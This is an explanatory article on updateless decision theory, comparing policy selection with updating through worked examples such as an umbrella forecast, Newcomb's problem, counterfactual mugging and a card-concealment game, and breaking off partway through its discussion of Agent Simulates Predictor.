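# Updateless decision theory: accepting losses in some cases for a better average result

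## What is the difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty for agents that observe something before they act, such as a weather forecast or the contents of a box. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action (or a probability of each action) to everything the agent might observe. According to UDT, the agent should find the policy that does best on average by the beliefs it held before the observation, then follow that policy for the observation it actually makes. Wei Dai set out the theory in 2009 in a post on the forum LessWrong, but the idea of choosing whole policies is older. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces it to work by David Gauthier in 1994.

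In the more familiar procedure, the agent observes first, then revises its beliefs and picks the action that looks best by the revised beliefs. The two procedures lead to the same act in nearly all everyday decisions. In the unusual problems where they differ, an agent that keeps to its policy may knowingly accept a loss in the situation it is in, because the policy does better on average across all the situations it could have been in.

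### An umbrella and a forecast

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to measure how good an outcome is for an agent. In the examples here, utility is linear in dollars, so a second thousand dollars is worth as much as the first and risk aversion plays no part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

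The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the walker can also hear a forecast before leaving, and that 100 typical mornings divide up as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Rain follows | Dry weather follows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 30 | 10 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 6 | 54 |

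Each of the four cells is a branch, one of the ways things might turn out. The prior is the set of probabilities the walker assigns before hearing the forecast. The prior probability of rain is 36%. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. The probability of rain becomes 30 out of 40, or 75%, after a forecast of rain, and 6 out of 60, or 10%, after a forecast of dry weather.

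Carrying the umbrella costs the walker $2 in nuisance, whether or not it rains, and getting soaked costs $10. An updateful walker decides separately after each forecast, choosing the action that is best by the updated probabilities. After a forecast of rain, leaving the umbrella at home costs $7.50 on average (75% of $10), which is more than the $2 for carrying it, so the walker takes it. After a forecast of dry weather, leaving it at home costs only $1 on average, so the walker leaves it.

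An updateless walker compares policies before hearing anything. There are four of them, and each has an ex ante value, the expected utility computed from the prior across all branches:

| Policy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | −$2.00 |
| Never take it | −$3.60 |
| Take it only after a forecast of rain | −$1.40 |
| Take it only after a forecast of dry weather | −$4.20 |

The third policy is the best, and it prescribes the same actions the updateful walker takes on both kinds of morning. It is also better than the walker's best option without a forecast, which is to carry the umbrella every day at a cost of $2.

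### Why the two procedures usually agree

The agreement does not depend on the figures. Write π for a policy, π(o) for the action it assigns to observation o, P(b) for the prior probability of branch b, and u(b, a) for the utility of taking action a in branch b. The ex ante value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(b) × u(b, π(o)), summed over all branches b, where o is the observation the agent makes in b.

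Now group the branches by observation. Every branch in a group has the same o, and its prior probability is the probability of the observation times the probability of the branch given the observation, P(o) × P(b | o). So

V(π) = Σ P(o) × [ Σ P(b | o) × u(b, π(o)) ],

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over the branches in which the agent makes that observation.

The bracket for a given o contains the action π(o) and no other part of the policy. A policy may also combine any action at one observation with any action at another. To make the whole sum as large as possible, it is therefore enough to make each bracket as large as possible alone, and multiplying a bracket by P(o) does not change which action is best inside it. But the bracket is just the expected utility of the action π(o) by the updated probabilities. Maximising it is what the updateful agent does. The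 best policy therefore assigns to every observation an action that is best after updating on it. (Observations with prior probability zero are an exception of sorts, since they contribute nothing to the sum and the ex ante value leaves the agent's behaviour there open.)

The walker's sum is 0.4 times the result on mornings with a forecast of rain plus 0.6 times the result on other mornings. The highest possible values of these two terms are 0.4 × (−$2) and 0.6 × (−$1), which add up to the −$1.40 in the table.

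Separation also saves work. With two actions and twenty possible observations, there are over a million deterministic policies. When the ex ante value separates, the agent can instead make twenty comparisons of two actions each, putting off each comparison until the observation arrives, without losing any ex ante value. The statistician Leonard Savage described planning a whole policy in advance as "look before you leap" and choosing each action when it is needed as "cross that bridge when you come to it". As *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts, he thought Bayesian decision theory (the theory of updating and maximising expected utility) was strictly valid only in a "small world", where it is always feasible to look before you leap.

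### What a predictor changes

The derivation assumes that the action a policy assigns to an observation matters only in the branches where the agent makes that observation. This assumption is easy to overlook because weather, dice and most markets satisfy it. For example, whether it rains after a dry forecast does not depend on what the walker would have done after a different forecast.

This assumption can fail when there is a predictor. In this literature, a predictor (often called Omega) is a being or program that predicts what the agent would do and acts on that prediction. Suppose a predictor pays the walker $10 when dry weather is forecast, but only if it predicted that the walker would have left the umbrella at home had rain been forecast. When rain is forecast, it pays nothing. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong.

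After a forecast of rain, the updateful calculation is the same as before. Taking the umbrella costs $2, leaving it costs $7.50 on average, and no payment is on offer that morning either way. The ex ante values are quite different:

| Policy | Without the predictor | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Never take it | −$3.60 | +$2.40 |
| Take it only after a forecast of rain | −$1.40 | −$1.40 |
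| Take it only after a forecast of dry weather | −$4.20 | +$1.80 |

The best policy is now never to take the umbrella. The bracket for the dry forecast in the formula now contains the action assigned to the rainy one, so the walker can no longer maximise each bracket separately. Going without the umbrella after a forecast of rain costs an extra $5.50 on 40% of mornings, or $2.20 on average, and brings in $10 on the other 60%, or $6 on average. Counterfactual mugging, the best-known problem of this type, has the same structure, with a coin toss in place of the forecast.

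Choosing an action and choosing a policy can still lead to the same behavior when the assumption fails. If the predictor paid only $3, the best policy would still be to take the umbrella after a forecast of rain. That changes once the payment exceeds about $3.67. Yudkowsky's *Updateless decision theories* likewise says that the two principles give identical policies in normal problems but may not in some problems with predictors. It adds that problems are fair to an updateful theory only when the payoff depends on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually receives. Updateless theories are built for a wider class of problems, in which the payoff may depend on how the agent would behave given any input.

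Soares and Fallenstein claim that whenever the two methods differ, agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on what they observe. They reason that "do whatever looks best after updating" is itself a policy, so an agent choosing among policies can always adopt it, whereas an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always act as the best policy requires. This is correct, and close to trivial, as a claim about ex ante value, since the best policy in a set is at least as good as any other. It leaves open whether ex ante value is still the right standard after the forecast. A walker who hears that rain is likely and leaves the umbrella behind expects to be $5.50 worse off that morning, and knows that the predictor pays only on mornings when the forecast says rain is unlikely. Before hearing the forecast, the same walker would gladly have promised to leave the umbrella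 behind. Both assessments use the same utilities and prior, but the earlier one averages over every branch, while the later one averages only over the branches that are still possible after the forecast.

### Newcomb's problem, and what it cannot settle

Philosophers first discussed predictors in a different dispute, about what it means to evaluate an action. Robert Nozick published the central example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

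Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would cause. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the probability p that the million is there is the same for both options. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and CDT recommends it.

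Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that EDT and CDT differ in a single term. For a hidden state s, here the contents of the box, EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given the action, while CDT uses P(s). They add that EDT can favour one box even if the predictor is not much better than chance, provided the stakes are high enough. With Newcomb's amounts, the accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%. Philosophers have long disagreed about the right answer. In a 2009 survey that the paper cites, 31.4% of the 931 respondents favoured two boxes, 21.3% favoured one, and nearly half took neither side.

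One-boxing in Newcomb's problem does not show that an agent is updateless. A UDT agent takes one box, and so does an EDT agent that updates on everything it sees. Before choosing, the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so it has nothing to update on, and choosing a policy amounts to choosing a single action.

A test of updating must let the agent observe something before it chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box upon seeing it full. If the predictor instead tried to forecast what the agent will actually do, an agent could adopt the policy of taking only the second box exactly when it is empty, and every prediction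 would be false. A forecast of the agent's response to one specified observation is a forecast about its policy, and no policy can guarantee that such a forecast is wrong.

An agent that sees the million and updates on it has a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. What it does is no longer evidence about the contents, because it can see them, so EDT and CDT now agree on taking both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time will have foreseen this and will usually have left the box empty, and agents of this kind average $11,000. The policy of taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty averages $990,010. Here the action assigned to one observation, a full box, affects how likely the agent is to make that observation at all, which is another way for the ex ante value to stop separating. MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories on both problems:

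| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box |

In the second column, a theory's verdict depends on whether it updates. The first column does not follow this pattern. In its last row, updateless CDT gives a different verdict from ordinary CDT even though the agent has no observation to ignore. This is because ordinary CDT evaluates the effects of changing the act, which comes after the prediction, while updateless CDT evaluates the effects of changing the agent's decision rule, which was in place before the prediction and helped to cause it.

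In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, comparing policies instead of acts is not enough. An agent could compare policies and still condition on the full box in front of it. Every policy that takes both boxes would then come out $1,000 ahead, just as the act does. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the agent has to both choose a policy instead of an act and leave its observation out of the calculation that ranks the policies.

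## How does updateless decision theory reach a decision?

In Wei Dai's procedure, an observation plays no part in ranking the options and instead enters the decision as the input to a program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It returns another string, Y, which is its decision. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" does not yet appear in it. The version Dai described there is now called UDT 1.0.

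### The world as a program

Dai treats each possible world as a program that runs from start to finish and may call S along the way, much as a spreadsheet calls a function. The agent does not know which world it lives in, so it keeps a list of such programs. In the simplest case it gives each program a probability and gives each way the program could run a utility. The probabilities are its prior, and they stay the same when the input arrives. For each output Y that it could return on the input X, the agent then does the following:

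1. It supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It works out how every program on the list would run if that were so. A program that calls S with input X receives Y. A program that calls some other subroutine which always gives the same output as S is affected too, even if the two pieces of code look nothing alike.
3. It multiplies the utility of each result by the prior probability and adds up the products, including those for programs in which it never receives X.

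It returns the output with the highest total.

The second step is the hard one, and Dai uses a "mathematical intuition" for it. This is a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the ways the programs might run if the agent produced a particular output. He assumes the agent has this subroutine but does not explain how to build it.

His first example is a short program for counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100 and the program tosses a fair coin. On heads, it calls S with the input "heads" and takes the $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails it asks the agent nothing. A predictor works out what S would have returned on "heads" and adds $10,000 to the balance if the answer is "give $100". (Other authors often swap heads and tails.) If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that has just received the input "heads" arrives at these figures:

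| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Keep it | $100 | $100 | $100 |

S therefore returns "give $100". An updateful agent would at this point assign the tails branch zero probability and compare losing nothing with losing $100. The updateless answer holds even if the predictor is not very accurate. Giving costs $100 in half of the cases and can bring in $10,000 in the other half, so it has a better average result whenever it raises the chance of the $10,000 payment by more than one percentage point.

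### The formulas

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) restates Dai's procedure in mathematical notation, which makes it easier to compare with updateful choice. Here h is a complete history of how everything turns out, U(h) is its utility, o is the observation the agent has made, and a is an action. All the sums below run over histories.

**Updateful choice** (in its evidential form): take the action a that maximises Σ P(h | o, a) × U(h).

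**UDT 1.0**: take the action a that maximises Σ M(o, a, h) × U(h).

**UDT 1.1**: find the policy π that maximises Σ M(π, h) × U(h), then take the action π(o).

M stands for the mathematical intuition. M(o, a, h) is the probability that h would be the history if the agent's program returned a on input o, and M(π, h) is the probability that h would be the history if the program followed policy π throughout.

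The first two formulas look almost the same, but they use o differently. Conditioning on o in P(h | o, a) removes every history in which the agent does not observe o. M(o, a, h) uses o only to identify which of the program's outputs the agent is making a supposition about, so histories in which the agent observes something else keep their weight. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes UDT 1.0 as simply dropping the observations, which is a little too brief because without o the agent would not know which of its outputs it was choosing.

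An agent that never updates can still leave most of the world out of its calculations. Dai points out that a program adds the same amount to every output's total if it never calls S with the current input and does not otherwise depend on the output. The agent can skip such a program without changing how the outputs rank. In an ordinary problem, such as the umbrella without a predictor, the agent can skip every branch that its observation rules out, so it makes the same choice as an agent that updates.

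### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010, Dai described a problem that UDT 1.0 can get wrong. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one.

Copy 1 needs to know what would happen if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, and the shared code does not determine how the two outputs are related. Copy 1 might assume that if it picks A, copy 2 will pick A as well. Nothing distinguishes the two options except their names, so it should assume the same about B. Both options then appear to be worth nothing, even though $10 is available.

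Suppose copy 1 instead assumes that copy 2 will pick whichever option it does not pick itself. Both options then appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the option that comes first in the alphabet, which is A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A. They get nothing, and the assumption that S would return different options on the two inputs was false. Breaking the tie with a coin flip would help somewhat, because the copies would then choose differently half the time and average $5.

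Dai's remedy was UDT 1.1. Each copy puts its number aside and compares complete policies:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies also tie, so UDT 1.1 needs a tie-break too, but one that chooses between policies. If both copies take whichever of the two comes first alphabetically, they both settle on "A on input 1, B on input 2". Each copy then looks up its own number, so copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B.

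The tie-break must not depend on a copy's number. If copy 1 favoured the third policy in the table and copy 2 the fourth, both would pick A. Independent coin flips could have the same result. McAllister builds this requirement into his definition, in which the search for the best policy uses no input. Two copies that run the same search with the same tie-break get the same policy, so UDT 1.1 cannot fail in this problem. This argument covers copies with the same code and preferences. Agents that differ in either may not settle on the same policy.

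UDT 1.0 can also succeed. The copies would choose correctly if its mathematical intuition happened to predict that option A leads to $10 and option B to nothing on input 1, and the reverse on input 2. But whoever supplied those predictions would already have decided which copy should do what, and nothing in UDT 1.0 would lead an agent to make them.

The same failure can occur without a tie. In an example from LessWrong's wiki entry, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent treats its answer for the other side of the coin as independent of its current choice, and gives a 90% probability to that answer being $10. Asking for $10 is then worth $9 on average (90% of $10), while asking for $20 is worth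 only $2 (10% of $20). The agent therefore asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, which confirms its expectation. Any probability above two-thirds has this effect. UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and asks for $20 on both sides.

In both examples, UDT 1.0 considers one entry of the policy at a time and relies on a guess about the rest. No change to a single entry can improve the policy "always ask for $10", because changing one answer reduces the payment to zero, even though changing both would double it. When the ex ante value separates by observation, as it does in everyday problems, improving the entries one by one leads to the best policy.

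### How many policies are there?

Comparing whole policies takes far more work than comparing actions for a single observation, as UDT 1.0 does. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, deterministic policies, whereas UDT 1.0 would compare only two actions for the observation it has made. With three actions, the number of policies rises to 59,049.

In Dai's set-up, the observation is everything the agent remembers and senses, so there are many more possible inputs and policies. Thirty bits of memory allow about a billion different inputs. The number of policies, or ways to assign one of two actions to each input, has more than 300 million digits. No agent could list them all. Dai describes an exhaustive search only because it is simple to explain, and expects a real agent to find good outputs in some cleverer way.

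The agent has to search for the best policy only once. If it remembers that policy, McAllister notes, it can look up its action from then on without calculating expected utility again.

### What the observation is for

It is easy to read "updateless" as meaning that the agent ignores what it learns. Dai's second example shows why this is wrong. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a higher score the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. (The score is the logarithm of that probability.)

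Counting each ball separately, there are 3,628,800 orders in which the balls can come out. The policy with the best average score across all of them is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. This gives 5/10 for the first draw, 4/9 for the second if the first ball was red, and 3/8 for the third if the first two were red. An agent that updates would get the same probabilities, but the updateless agent gets them by looking up the history of draws in its policy. Its actions respond fully to what it has seen, although it ranked the policies by their average score over every order, including those the draws have since ruled out.

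Yudkowsky made the same point in a reply to the researcher Martín Soto, whose writing on the limits of updatelessness had portrayed updateless agents as afraid of information. Yudkowsky argued that, for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted in that branch. The reaction may not be the best one for that branch on its own, but the agent never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed and said his portrayal was a caricature meant as illustration. He was interested in which of its future actions an agent should let depend on which information, given that it must decide this from its prior.

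Sometimes the best policy is to ignore an observation. When a predictor pays the walker $10 for going without an umbrella, the walker leaves it at home after either forecast. The walker can still work out from the forecast that the chance of rain is 75%, but does not use that figure to rank policies. Some philosophers call a similar willingness to carry out an earlier plan resolute choice.

Updateful agents have a reason to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that an EDT agent facing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem would pay for a blindfold, because it knows that it will take both boxes if it sees the million and that the predictor knows this too. An updateless agent would not need the blindfold, since it takes one box with or without it.

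### Working out what a policy leads to

Two updateless agents with the same prior and utilities can still choose differently, because they may disagree about M, the term for what would happen if the agent followed a given policy. Soares and Fallenstein therefore distinguish two ideas in Dai's theory, selecting policies without updating and evaluating them by their logical consequences. Under the second idea, supposing that an algorithm gives a different output means supposing that it does so everywhere it runs.

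A prisoner's dilemma between twins isolates the second idea. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent and an exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither observes anything before choosing, so updating makes no difference.

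A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect on the other room and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is strong evidence that the twin will cooperate. An agent that considers logical consequences also cooperates, but because both rooms contain the same decision procedure, so supposing that it returns "cooperate" in one and "defect" in the other would be contradictory.

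MacDermott and colleagues arrange decision theories in a grid by these two features. Each cell below gives a theory's choice in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, followed by its choice against the twin:

| | Evidential | Causal | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** | two boxes, cooperate | two boxes, defect | two boxes, cooperate |
| **Updateless** | one box, cooperate | one box, defect | one box, cooperate |

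The agent's choice about the boxes depends only on the row, and its choice about the twin depends only on the column. An updateless causal agent selects a policy but still defects against its twin, because it thinks its choice determines only what its own hardware does, and the twin runs on separate hardware.

Their graphs also show why an agent has to both select a policy and stop conditioning on what it has seen. Each graph has one node for the agent's decision and another for its decision rule, which is the agent's policy in a problem with a single decision. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the rule affects the prediction, which affects the money. If a causal agent considers changing only its decision, the rule stays the same, and so does the prediction. If it considers changing the rule but conditions on seeing the full box, that observation already fixes the prediction.

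In practice, not conditioning on the observation matters more than choosing a rule instead of an act. MacDermott and colleagues admit that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule would change what an agent does if it still conditions on its observation, so they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". UDT 1.0 supports their preference, because it does not condition on the observation and takes one box in the transparent problem, even though it selects only one entry of the rule.

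### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) belongs in the updateless row and the logical column. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as treating one's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asking which output would have the best result. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336. It makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. Likewise, an FDT agent doesn't imagine its choice changing while an accurate prediction of that choice stays the same.

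The formula for functional decision theory (FDT) starts from causal decision theory (CDT) and makes two changes. First, a CDT agent sets the variable for its physical act in its model of the world and follows the effects, while an FDT agent sets the variable for the output of its decision function, so anything else that depends on the function changes too. Second, a CDT agent conditions its model on each new observation, while an FDT agent switches to the variable for what its function returns on the new input and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

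This formula selects an action for the current input, as UDT 1.0 does. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

FDT and updateless EDT agree on everything in the grid, but they disagree on the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard analysis, an EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion is not a prediction of its choice and does not depend on its decision function. The case is weaker evidence against EDT than it may seem, since Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some refined versions of EDT smoke, and MacDermott and colleagues note that philosophers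 doubt whether the problem is well defined.

It is less clear which column UDT belongs in. LessWrong's wiki entry describes Dai's approach as closer to EDT and quotes Nate Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs. Dai hopes instead to find a way to condition on logical facts while uncertain about them. MacDermott and colleagues think UDT and FDT are meant to capture the same kind of dependence, and they group the two together. They add that neither theory has a full formal definition, so this is a judgement about what the theories' authors intended.

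Both theories are missing the same piece. To use FDT's formula, an agent needs a graph of everything that depends on its decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to discover such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Updateless EDT requires only the statistical relation between decision rules and results, which one could in principle observe. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute.

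Soares and Fallenstein describe proof-based UDT, an attempt to do without the graph. The algorithm has a list of outcomes from best to worst and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome and working down the list, it looks for a mathematical proof that some policy would lead to that outcome, and it returns the first policy for which it finds one. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the first policy on the list. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it can find no proof that either choice leads to $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The algorithm would need to determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, but Soares and Fallenstein offer it only as a definition of the best policy.

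Even as a definition, the algorithm has a flaw, because in logic a false statement implies everything. Take a simple program that always returns "low". One can prove that it never returns "medium", and it follows that if it returned "medium", the best possible outcome would result. The algorithm may then name "medium" as the program's best policy. This problem does not arise when the algorithm evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would conclude that the policy led to the best outcome and would choose it, which contradicts the proof. So no such proof exists, provided that arithmetic is consistent.

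## In which cases does the best policy cost the agent something, and what does it gain?

An updateless agent gives something up only when its policy requires an action that it would reject if it updated. The best-known example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, who never lies and always predicts correctly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

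An agent whose policy is to pay loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads, which averages 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets nothing on either side. (Dai's program swaps the sides of the coin and starts the agent with $100, which adds $100 to both averages.)

After the coin lands tails, an agent that updates on this result refuses to pay under both CDT and EDT, because paying would neither cause a gain in its branch nor be evidence of one.

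Nesov adds several conditions that remove the ordinary reasons for paying the $100. The agent learns of the game too late to sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which would have made paying the cheaper option. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent cannot justify paying by assuming that a real counterpart somewhere is collecting the $10,000.

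Readers of Nesov's post tried to make paying feel natural. One suggested imagining that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had apologised, saying that it would have paid $10,000 but its simulation of the agent had refused to pay on tails. Anyone in that position would wish to be someone who pays, but the agent whom Omega asks for money knows that the coin landed tails.

Another reader offered a more ordinary story, in which a lottery company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Two readers said they would repay him. But the case for doing so rests largely on your continuing relationship with Bob and your wish to encourage such favours, and Nesov's conditions exclude both reasons. Also, nothing in the story makes Bob's decision to hand over a winning ticket depend on whether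 you would have paid for a losing one.

### How likely must heads be, and how good the predictor?

Write q for the prior probability of heads and r for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that it correctly predicts the agent's response on tails, whichever policy the agent has. On heads, a payer gets the $10,000 with probability r, and a refuser gets it with probability 1 − r, when the predictor makes a mistake. So

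V(pay) = q × r × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100

V(refuse) = q × (1 − r) × $10,000

and paying has the higher ex ante value when

q × (2r − 1) × $10,000 > (1 − q) × $100.

If the predictor is always right (r = 1), paying is better whenever the probability of heads, q, exceeds 100/10,100, or about 1%. With a fair coin, paying is better whenever the predictor's accuracy, r, exceeds 50.5%. If the predictor is right only 60% of the time, q has to exceed about 4.8%.

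After seeing tails, the updateful agent sets q to zero. This makes the left side of the inequality zero, so the agent has no reason to pay, however large the prize or accurate the predictor. The updateless agent would pay even if the price were much higher than $100. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, paying has a positive average result at any price below $10,000, so the agent would hand over $9,999 after losing the toss.

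Some readers proposed a version with much higher stakes, in which Omega would have revealed how to build a safe artificial intelligence on heads and asks the agent to murder fifteen people on tails. One replied that anyone who seems to face such a request is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Another called this a dodge, since one can still ask what a sane agent should do. Doubt about one's sanity is a good reason for a real person to refuse, but it changes the probabilities without settling whether it is rational to accept a loss in one branch for a gain in another.

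The agent's prior also has to include predictors that reward the opposite behaviour. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability n and otherwise meets Omega, who tosses its coin as before. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − n) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth n × $10,000, so paying is better only if n is below about 33%. An updateless agent cannot drop No-mega from the calculation when Omega turns up, because that would be updating. Whether it should pay therefore depends on the probability its prior gave each predictor. The prior matters even more when the mugging is repeated on a single coin or when a digit of pi replaces the coin.

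### A card game without Omega

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging but a much more ordinary opponent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

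Bob does best by stating what he believes. If he believes the card is high with probability b and states probability p, his expected loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − b), so his loss is smallest when p equals b.

Alice plays only once. Bob is in another room and cannot read her face, but he is good at working out how she reasons. Alice has four policies:

| Alice's policy | High card | Low card | Average |
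|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal both cards | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Show only a low card | −$1.00 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| Show only a high card | −$1.00 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| Show both cards | −$1.00 | $0 | −$0.50 |

Under the last three policies, Bob always ends up knowing the card. For example, if Alice shows only low cards, he can infer that a concealed card is high. If she conceals both high and low cards, his probability that the card is high stays at 50%, which costs her 0.5² dollars, or 25 cents, each time.

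If Alice draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero, so an updateful Alice shows it. But Bob can predict that she would, so if she had drawn a high card, hiding it would have given it away and cost her a dollar. An updateless Alice hides the low card. This costs her 25 cents when the card is low, saves her 75 cents when it is high, and halves her average loss from 50 cents to 25.

The result holds even if the cards are not equally likely. If a high card has probability h and Bob knows this, concealing both cards costs Alice h² on average, while any policy that lets Bob identify the card costs her h. Concealment therefore saves her h − h² on average, which is positive whenever h is between 0 and 1. If the cards are equally likely and Alice shows half of her low cards, Bob puts the probability that a hidden card is high at two-thirds, and her average loss is about 33 cents, between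 the losses from full concealment and full disclosure.

Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The ratio of gain to loss is 3 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, but an agent that knows its branch still gives something up for a branch it is not in. Bob needs no supernatural powers, but he must have a good idea of Alice's policy. If he assumed that she always showed low cards, regardless of her actual policy, he would assume any hidden card was high. Hiding a low card would then cost her a dollar and gain her nothing in the other branch.

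People do something similar when they decline to answer a harmless question so that declining a sensitive one will not give them away. They usually expect more questions, though, so an updateful person can have the same habit. Alice will never play again, so her only reason to conceal a low card is that the same policy helps her in the branch where she draws a high one.

### Who receives the gain?

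Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, distinguishes two kinds of problem by who benefits from an updateless choice. In an all-upside case, the choice is better for the agent in the situation it is in. In a mixed-upside case, such as counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent, in branches that the choosing agent no longer believes in. The claim that the choice has a higher expected value then depends entirely on the prior. The distinction matters because supporters of updateless theories often cite their success in a range of problems, many of which involve no sacrifice for another branch.

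Demski's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can reason about the agent's general behaviour but cannot run the agent's full calculation. The agent can run the predictor's calculation, so it can find out with certainty what is in the opaque box.

An agent that does this and updates on the answer takes both boxes, because taking both is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the answer is. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that predictably takes one box, whatever its later calculations show, gets $1,000,000, so the first agent ends up $999,000 worse off for using its extra computing power.

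*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015), a post that takes the problem from Gary Drescher and a formal model of it from Vladimir Slepnev, shows how proof-based UDT falls into this trap. The algorithm looks for a proof of the best outcome first, then works down. The agent uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and has time for very long proofs. The predictor searches only shorter proofs but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, from which it can prove that the agent's axioms are sound. The argument then runs as follows:

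1. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by tracing the predictor's calculation step by step. It then proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both.
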